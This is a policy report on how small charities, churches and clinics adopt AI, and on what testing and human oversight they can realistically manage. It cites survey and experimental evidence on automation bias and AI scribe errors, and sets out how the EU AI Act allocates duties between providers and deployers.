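### The 60% figure and the meaning of a policy

The widely repeated statistic that 60% of nonprofits lack the in-house expertise to assess AI tools comes from the AI Equity Project 2025, a survey by the consultancy Namaste Data. According to Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness*, 850 people who worked in or with nonprofits filled in a questionnaire between May and July 2025. About two-thirds were in the United States and the rest in Canada, 55% represented organisations with fewer than 50 employees, and 43% held executive posts. The 60% is therefore a share of the people who chose to take part, rather than of nonprofits.

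Faunalytics describes a lack of expertise "to assess AI tools", but Giving Compass' *Is Your Nonprofit Ready for AI?* says only that 60% cite a lack of in-house expertise, which might instead mean that nobody can set the tools up. Accounts of the same survey also disagree about policies. Giving Compass says that 6.9% of nonprofits have an internal policy guiding AI use, while Das (2025), in *What AI equity for nonprofits really looks like*, puts the share at about 15%. Meena Das founded Namaste Data, so neither number is easy to dismiss. The 60% is still believable as a rough estimate because other surveys had similar results. In one covered by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, 64% of nonprofit leaders named a lack of in-house expertise as an obstacle to improving their technology, and 62% said they had no time to vet and introduce new tools properly.

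Surveys include questions about AI policies because they are short and have yes-or-no answers, but having a written policy doesn't make an organisation competent. A charity can download a template, change the name and never open it again, while a careful manager who checks every answer against the current rules may have no written policy. In Canada, about three-quarters of AI policies covered what data staff may enter and how to protect privacy. Somewhat fewer gave guidance on reviewing AI-generated content, and only about half explained when to disclose the use of AI. These rules are sensible for staff who draft letters with a chatbot, but they wouldn't help the office manager discover that a chatbot has started giving the wrong eviction deadline.

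Questionnaires cannot measure how often an organisation's AI tools make mistakes, because respondents can only report errors that somebody has already found. Testing whether staff would notice the mistakes takes experiments on human reviewers. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact* covers a survey by the software company Virtuous, which described outcome tracking as "very rare" and found that most nonprofits rely on informal observation.

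### Congregations

Estimates of how many American churches use AI range from a third to more than three-quarters. Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most careful sample. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of Protestant churches in September 2025 and spoke to 1,003 senior pastors, giving a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Barna, a Christian research company, and Pushpay, which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,306 church leaders that November and December, recruiting about half from each company's own network. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* presents a third survey, which received 509 responses.

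| Survey | What counted as use | Share using AI | Churches with an AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeway Research | Pastor uses AI for ministry, regularly or as an experiment | 42% | No figure |
| Barna and Pushpay | Church uses AI in any part of its ministry or operations | 33% | 5% |
| Barna and Pushpay | Pastor uses AI personally at least once a month | 60% | 5% |
| State of AI in the Church | Church leader uses AI weekly or daily | 78% | 9% |

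Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. In a single survey, Barna and Pushpay got 33% when they asked about the church's use of AI and 60% when they asked about the pastor's own use. A pastor who plans holidays with ChatGPT belongs in the second figure but perhaps not the first. Lifeway Research asked about the pastor's use of AI for ministry, a question that falls between the two.

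The two surveys also reached different people. ChurchTechToday ran its survey with a church network's AI programme and with AI for Church Leaders, an online community of more than 8,100 pastors interested in AI. Members of that community probably use AI more than other clergy. Lifeway's sample also contains many small churches, where use is lower. Among pastors of churches with fewer than 50 people in attendance, 28% said they were ignoring AI, while 58% of those with 250 or more were experimenting with it or using it regularly.

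Some pastors may use AI without knowing it, because it is part of many everyday tools, Scott McConnell, the director of Lifeway Research, says in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026). Their survey answers about AI use may therefore be wrong. For the question of duties, this matters more than the exact percentage of pastors who use AI, because a church can't tell its members about a feature it doesn't know its software contains.

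The two policy figures are both low, and they are much closer together than the figures for use. Even among church leaders interested enough to answer a survey about AI, fewer than one in ten had a formal policy at their church. A lack of technical skill does not easily explain this. Louvis (2026), in *Most pastors use AI. Almost none have a plan for it*, reports for Pushpay that 64% of the church leaders called AI policies important. Louvis suggests that most churches would need only a 30-minute staff conversation about where AI is appropriate and who answers for it, and that most have not scheduled one. In ChurchTechToday's survey, 9% of churches were writing a policy, 29% planned to but had not started, and 28% had no plans to.

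A church doesn't need technical staff to tell its congregation about its use of AI, but few churches do so formally. Exponential's *Your Church Needs an AI Policy, and Here's How To Start* (2026) reports that 7% of the churches surveyed have a disclosure statement and 51% have not addressed AI with the congregation in any way. ChurchTechToday's account of the same survey gives 46% for churches that have disclosed nothing.

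Churches have an advantage over the charity with its all-night chatbot. In most of the uses that church leaders listed, such as newsletters, graphics, devotional material and discussion questions, someone sees the output before it reaches the public. Contradicting the church's teaching was an ethical concern for 75% of ChurchTechToday's respondents, and a pastor is better placed than any software company to notice it. Only 9% picked chatbots for websites and discipleship as the new capability they most wanted to explore. If more churches adopt chatbots, the advantage will shrink, because nobody at the church will read the answers before the public does.

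### Clinics and hospitals

The best recent source on small medical practices is a letter from the Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the US Small Business Administration (SBA) that represents small firms before the rest of the government. The office held a roundtable on AI in clinical care in January 2026 with more than seventy participants, and its letter to the health secretary on February 23 summarises their views (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026).

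According to the letter, many small hospitals and clinical offices have no dedicated structure for governing AI and no legal or technical experts, so they are less able to assess vendors' claims, manage risk or negotiate contracts. Clinicians weren't sure how to interpret the results of diagnostic tools or how the algorithms weigh different variables. Participants worried that updates might change a tool's diagnostic performance without notice, and asked who would be liable after the manufacturer altered the algorithm. They reported "no clear standards or means to test AI diagnostic tools", although the letter also mentions benchmarks developed by companies and universities. One hospital did report a benefit from AI, saying that automatic transcription saved twenty minutes of paperwork for every new patient.

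The letter doesn't give the number of participants who held each view, and it also advocates a policy, asking the health department to explore protection from liability for health systems whose tools meet national standards. Like BSA's members, who have a reason to describe deployers as well placed to test, small practices have a reason to describe themselves as unable to. The clinicians' account is credible because organisations with far more money and staff also leave tests undone.

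Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues studied those larger organisations in *Health Affairs*, using responses from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy and biases*). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, software that estimates, for instance, which inpatients are likely to deteriorate. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which means working less well for some groups of patients than for others. Both figures refer to checks on the hospital's own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

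Checks on local data matter because a model that predicts well in a large city hospital may do badly somewhere else. Nong pointed out that rural hospitals and others with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf products whose designers may have had very different patients in mind. Yet the hospitals that most need local checks were less likely to make them. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models for accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, had developed their own models or belonged to a larger health system.

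Newer federal data suggest that hospitals may well have improved. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health technology policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored it after introduction. But ASTP adds that fewer did so for all or most of their models, so a hospital that checked one model out of ten could count towards the 82%. Nong's figures also cover only checks on local data, and part of the rise could come from a change in how hospitals understood the question.

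Small hospitals are still much less likely to have these tools. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024 half of critical access hospitals, which are small and at least 35 miles from the next hospital, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of others. The figures for rural and urban hospitals were 56% and 81%. Since many of the smallest hospitals don't use these tools, the 82% mostly describes larger ones. The data don't cover a practice with two doctors and a receptionist, which is unlikely to test more thoroughly than a hospital with its own IT department.

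Most hospitals also get at least some of their models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* puts the share at 80%. It also reports that 90% of hospitals with the market-leading records system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of those with other systems. For many small hospitals, the decision about AI may depend mainly on which records system they bought years ago.

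### How many cases a test needs

Small organisations face an obstacle to testing that training or a consultant wouldn't remove: they don't have enough cases. Suppose that a chatbot answers a fraction *e* of questions wrongly and a member of staff asks it *n* questions. If the errors are independent, the chance that she sees none of them is:

*(1 − e)ⁿ*

If a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong, about one in five charities (21%) that test it with thirty questions would see no mistakes. Thirty correct answers are good evidence only that the error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, a charity would need to ask about 300 questions and find no mistakes.

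Thirty questions can still catch a gross fault, such as a chatbot that gives the old eviction deadline every time. An adviser who knows the deadline has changed can catch this with one question. Spot checks by people who know the subject are therefore useful, as long as nobody treats them as a measure of how often the chatbot is wrong.

Tests for bias need many more cases, because they compare groups. Suppose a clinic's tool misses 10% of cases of a condition among English-speaking patients and 15% among other patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the clinic needs almost 700 reliably diagnosed cases in each group. A small clinic might have 150 patients who don't speak English, most of them without the condition. This may be one reason fewer hospitals in Nong's study checked for bias than for accuracy.

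A records company with 500 such clinics as customers would have 75,000 patients in the smaller group. It might need legal permission to use their data, but it could gather enough to run a meaningful test for bias. An individual clinic can't do that at any price, so the company's advantage is more than a lower cost per customer.

### Inability, unwillingness and unclear rules

An organisation may leave a task undone because it can't do it, doesn't want to spend the time, or doesn't know the task is required. The surveys seldom separate these reasons, though each calls for a different response. A penalty may get an unwilling church to post a notice, but it won't help a clinic with too few patients do a task that requires 700.

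The evidence of what small organisations cannot do is strongest for work that needs specialists. Surveys give different answers about whether money or skill is the bigger problem, mostly because they ask different questions. In Britain, squeezed finances were the leading obstacle to digital progress in general, named by 63% of charities. When Amar and Ramsay asked about AI, the leading barrier was limited skills and technical expertise, at 56%. Lasby and Baker found that Canadian nonprofits ranked money below skills, expertise and training. In the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, 34% named a lack of staff time or capacity to learn as a major barrier to adopting AI, and 27% named cost. Money still affects access to skills, because a charity with a larger budget could hire someone who has them.

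One technical specialist can make a great difference. In a survey reported by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, hiring a dedicated technology or data specialist seemed to mark the point at which a nonprofit became ready for AI, more than reaching any level of staff or revenue. Wong and colleagues describe Mobile Pathways, an American immigration charity with a budget of about $1 million, whose AI platform helps legal aid workers follow their clients' cases. The charity arranges cybersecurity tests and expert reviews, vets its users, and sets different safeguards for general and case-specific questions. It has a small income, but it isn't a small deployer in the sense used here. A law that exempted organisations below a certain income would exempt Mobile Pathways and might still bind a much larger care home with no technical staff.

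When a task is easy and familiar, unwillingness, or at least low priority, is the better explanation for not doing it. The churches that call a policy important but haven't discussed one fit this description. Many of the 44% of British charities that take no action on AI risks probably do too, since even naming a responsible person or banning client names from chatbots would count as action. Das attributes nonprofits' low use of fair-AI practices to limited capacity rather than unwillingness, and cites respondents who lacked time and support. But lack of time can also reflect low priority, since staff who have no time to discuss AI still find time for what a funder or regulator requires.

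Hospitals also choose priorities. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report evaluating them locally than those that used them for tasks such as following up outpatients. Resources may explain part of the difference, but it would also make sense for a hospital to test first where a mistake could kill someone.

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of unclear rules. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify the candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement,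 and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with nothing on its website is in breach, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't apply to it. The count isn't specific to small employers, so it is evidence about how the rule works rather than about what they can do.

The clinicians at the SBA roundtable complained that they knew they were responsible for a misdiagnosis but didn't know what would count as a reasonable check of an AI tool. They suggested that the health department create model datasets on which small practices could test diagnostic tools, and that outside bodies certify tools so that each practice would not have to validate every product itself. Clearer rules alone would not be enough for practices that can't run the tests those rules require.

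The people in charge of a small organisation may not notice when it breaks a law, even one they have had years to learn. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied to small organisations since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. A manager may believe that the charity complies while a colleague pastes case notes into a free chatbot.

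Faunalytics reports that many North American respondents to the AI Equity Project, particularly those in small organisations, kept sensitive data on individual computers without clear processes. Candid, an American information service for nonprofits, found that only half of the nonprofit staff it surveyed had paid or enterprise versions of AI tools and that nearly a quarter used free ones. A small charity can buy the paid version and keep client names out of the free one, but most could not check how the supplier stores and protects the data.

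### Eight tasks for a small deployer

The ratings below apply to an organisation with no technical staff and no outside help. The survey figures don't directly measure complaints or local facts, so the ratings for those are based on what the tasks involve.

| Task | Can a small deployer do it? | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Yes, if it knows that the tool contains AI | Needs a sentence on a website or notice board. About half of the churches in ChurchTechToday's survey had disclosed nothing, which points to priorities rather than ability. |
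| Providing a route for complaints | Yes | Needs a named person and a telephone number or address. Staff can receive a complaint and correct the client's information, but usually can't trace the fault. |
| Checking local facts | Yes | Staff know the shelters, services and opening hours, and a pastor knows the church's teaching. |
| Stopping use | Yes for a separate tool; uncertain for a feature inside other software | A charity can remove a chatbot in minutes. Most hospitals that use predictive AI get models from their records supplier, and a clinic can't easily give up its records system. |
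| Reading logs | In part | Depends on access and staff time. In the survey that the Chronicle of Philanthropy covered, 62% of nonprofit leaders had no time to vet new tools properly, and reading transcripts is a continuing job. |
| Testing accuracy | Spot checks only | Thirty questions can reveal a gross fault but can't measure a low error rate. In 2023, 39% of hospitals with predictive models had not checked accuracy on their own data. |
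| Testing for bias | No | Too few cases, and seldom anyone to analyse them. In 2023, 56% of hospitals with predictive models had not done it on their own data. |
| Security | Basic precautions only | Staff can limit what they enter and use proper accounts. They can't inspect the supplier's systems, and three in ten small British charities have poor IT support and hardware or none. |

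## Human oversight by staff who are not AI specialists

Laws and supplier terms often rely on someone at the organisation using an AI tool to catch its mistakes. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, and Colorado's AI law defines what counts as meaningful human review. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a hospital clinic's account of software that drafts notes from consultations, states the usual rule in medicine: "The clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed."

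At the housing charity, a person can review the chatbot's answers only if an adviser uses it while meeting the tenant. Suppose the chatbot gives a 28-day deadline for the eviction claim when the correct one is 14 days. The tenant will leave with the wrong date unless the adviser notices that the answer may be wrong, has a few minutes to check, finds evidence from another source, and is free to correct it.

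### Noticing the error

People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists call this *automation bias* and first described it in aviation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diagnoses was. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

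Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. About half of the clinicians also saw images explaining what the model had relied on. With these explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

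People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a 14-point difference after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

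Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. A real product that usually works would also give its users a reason to trust it.

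In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied people whose work is much closer to the charity's. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help clients with food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 answered without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

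The chatbots helped overall. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76% of the questions right, compared with 49% in the control group. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Accuracy without chatbot | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of chatbot |
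|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

The last column follows from the others. Let *n* be the caseworkers' accuracy without a chatbot, *c* their accuracy with a correct suggestion and *w* their accuracy with a wrong one. A chatbot that is right a fraction *q* of the time gives them an average accuracy of *qc + (1 − q)w*. This is higher than *n* only if:

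*q > (n − w) / (c − w)*

On hard questions, a chatbot would improve the caseworkers' answers even if it were wrong four times out of five. On easy questions, the caseworkers do better without it unless it is right more than 81% of the time. The 81% figure is a rough estimate because only four questions were easy. The real chatbot that inspired the study performs close to that level. On a sample of 89 questions, it got 85% right in multiple-choice form and 76% when it had to write its own answers.

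The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot didn't change significantly with its quality. They also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on hard questions. Telling staff to be more suspicious would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

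### Evidence from outside the tool

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside help, so the experiment mainly tested whether people can recognise a wrong answer from memory. The housing adviser could look up the deadline on an official website in about a minute. The charity's own leaflets would be a poor check because the chatbot draws on them, so an error from an outdated leaflet would appear in both.

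Suppliers often provide an explanation with an AI system's answer, but the explanation comes from the same system. The evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation brought it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain.

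Written explanations can do better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats. In that experiment, 101 American radiologists made 2,020 assessments, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that seeing the AI's explanation also sometimes led people without medical training to the right answer when both they and the AI had misjudged a radiology report.

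Much of the difference may come from how easy an explanation is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. An adviser can easily check a quotation from the official rules that includes the words "14 days", but she would need to know housing law to check a paragraph of legal reasoning. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote policy documents word for word, but they haven't yet shown that this makes caseworkers more accurate.

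### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

Clinicians who use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are well placed to check the draft because they took part in the conversation, but they still have many errors to correct. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

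A physician among the researchers agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. The overall rate, however, depends heavily on the standard for confirming an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the checking model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors, up from 9.3%. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which some clinics would provide. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%.

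Other evaluations report rates that sound much lower. A study cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* found invented information in 1.47% of nearly 13,000 sentences. But if such errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. In the same study, 44% of the inventions were judged serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

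Omissions are harder to catch than invented information. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites an evaluation of 100 AI-written clinical summaries, of which two contained invented information and 25 left something out. A doctor can check each sentence of a summary against her memory of the consultation, but to notice a missing allergy she has to remember it without a prompt from the text.

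Some mistakes are obvious, such as when the cardiology clinic's scribe, working in Dutch, turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described a history of cancer. The clinic caught both mistakes, but a busy reader could more easily have missed the second because it sounds like something a doctor would write.

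Having clinicians draft notes together with the AI seems to help. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and medicine, reports that notes written this way had the highest approval rates. But approval is weak evidence of accuracy, because a reader can approve a note without noticing that something is missing.

Doctors missed many errors when they reviewed fluent AI-drafted replies to patients in an experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy.

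### Time and authority

Careful review uses up some of the time the tool is meant to save. If checking and correcting each note took three minutes, a clinician with 25 patients a day would spend an hour and a quarter on it. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* reports that, in an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients, AI-drafted replies could in some cases add editing work. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined every note before submission. That judgement no longer applies if a clinic fills the saved time with extra appointments and leaves no time to examine every note.

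Formal safety checks are even rarer than ordinary proofreading. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors, fewer than 5%. They may have read the others before signing, but they didn't record what they found.

More time doesn't guarantee better review. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to attend to. But the evidence on time pressure itself is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), and the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

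Authority is probably the easiest condition for a small organisation to meet. The charity's manager can tell the advisers that they may ignore the chatbot without asking anyone. Authority alone isn't enough, because the reviewers in the experiments above were free to reject the AI's answer. None of these experiments took that freedom away, so they don't show how much worse people would do if they had to justify every disagreement to a manager.

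### Conditions that make review more effective

Automation bias is weaker in some settings than in the most dramatic experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine that found it used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and were paid to finish quickly. But the mammogram experiment also tested experts on a familiar task and found a large effect, so expertise doesn't always prevent the bias.

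Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would catch an AI system's serious mistakes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation, which is good evidence that they weren't copying its assessments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those before sending them, but some of those edits may have been for tone or length rather than to correct errors.

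A nurse or caseworker's main advantage over the supplier is that they know the subject. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study conducted with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models couldn't reliably pick out the case notes relevant to a family's goals, especially in complicated cases. The task required social workers' judgement. A housing adviser may likewise know that a particular council always asks for a form that the rules don't mention.

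Staff can use that knowledge better if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which requiring this kind of independent judgement reduced over-reliance. An adviser could write "14 days" on a notepad before asking the chatbot. The method is free, but it takes time and doesn't help with questions she can't answer herself.

Warnings built into the tool can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).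 The trial tested the two kinds of warning together, so it doesn't show which one worked.

Automatic checks also have weaknesses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, which human reviewers also find difficult. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. If these were too frequent, staff would learn to ignore the checks or would reject correct answers.

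### The moral crumple zone

If the adviser doesn't notice the wrong deadline, people may blame her rather than the chatbot. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines this pattern in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

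One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a set amount of time to take over, so officially only the pilots could have failed. Suppliers create a similar effect when their terms tell customers to verify every answer, because any wrong answer that reaches a client then looks like the customer's mistake.

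The experiments support Elish's view that such failures often come from how people and machines work together. Caseworkers who would have answered 75% of the easy questions correctly got only 30% right when the chatbot misled them. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 19 of 20 doctors let at least one faulty message through. A court that treated catching every error as ordinary due care would set a standard that almost no competent professional meets.

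However, the reviewer is sometimes partly to blame. If an AI-drafted note describes a physical examination but the consultation took place by telephone, the doctor can tell that the passage is wrong and has the authority to delete it, which takes seconds. If she signs the note without reading it, she is partly at fault, although an employer who left her no time to read it shares the blame.

Elish's argument is also limited, because it concerns public blame rather than legal liability and relies on a few famous accidents. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators couldn't have known it was malfunctioning, and after months of investigation the blame fell on the manufacturer. A missed eviction deadline is unlikely to get publicity or a long investigation. The charity is exposed to blame simply because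 its name is the only one the tenant knows.

### Dividing oversight between the deployer and the supplier

The law can fairly require a small deployer to do the parts of oversight that depend on its own knowledge and authority. The charity can decide which questions the chatbot may answer without a person present, and can exclude court deadlines. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility. If the charity's advisers do use one for deadlines, they can check each answer against the official rules. Checking ten answers a week, at three minutes each, would take half an hour.

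A clinic can choose reviewers who know the subject, give them time, let them overrule the tool, and tell them where to look first. Fox and colleagues found that scribe errors were concentrated in allergies, medicines, patients' identities and, for telephone calls, examination findings. Checking those items in every note is a realistic duty even for a practice with two doctors.

It would be unfair to make a small deployer guarantee that its staff will catch every error, or to treat their signature as proof that the tool is safe. Staff also can't be expected to detect bias in a model's predictions. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians couldn't compensate for such bias even when shown an image of the irrelevant evidence the model had relied on.

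The supplier has to build any safeguards that require changes to the software. A chatbot can quote the relevant rule and link to it, and it can mark answers that conflict with other models' output. An AI scribe can flag a physical examination that appears in the note of a telephone call, and it can show the transcript next to the draft so that a doctor can check for omissions. For high-stakes decisions, the software can prompt users to enter their own judgement before it shows a recommendation.

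A supplier that relies on human review as a safeguard should also test whether the review works. Gosciak and colleagues needed 125 caseworkers to measure how people respond to wrong suggestions, and the charity's nine employees are too few to run a similar test. A supplier with thousands of customers could run such a trial before selling the tool and publish the share of planted errors that typical users caught.

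## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the supply chain

The EU AI Act makes the company that develops a risky AI system responsible for the system's design, testing and documentation, and gives whoever uses the system a shorter list of duties. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it from 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

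The Act has no general exemption for charities or small organisations. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. It therefore doesn't cover a British charity that advises only tenants in Britain, so this report assumes from here on that the housing charity is in Ireland.

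### High-risk systems

Most of the duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. The second is tied to the EU product laws listed in Annex I, including the one on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product must be assessed by an outside body.

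Whether an AI system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test. According to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses can't be high-risk under Annex III. Having a person check the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

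The housing charity's chatbot explains eviction rules, which isn't a listed use, so it is almost certainly not high-risk, however much a wrong deadline might harm a tenant. AI that the charity used on a council's behalf to decide who qualifies for housing support would be high-risk. So would software it bought to sort job applications, which the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives as an example of a high-risk use.

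The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, explains that the Commission wanted the start to depend on when standards and guidance were available, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Small deployers have not had to comply yet, so there is no evidence of how well they will manage.

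The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption suits products that don't change after sale. But a supplier may update software every few weeks, and a clinic that can't see the updates won't know when the exemption has ended.

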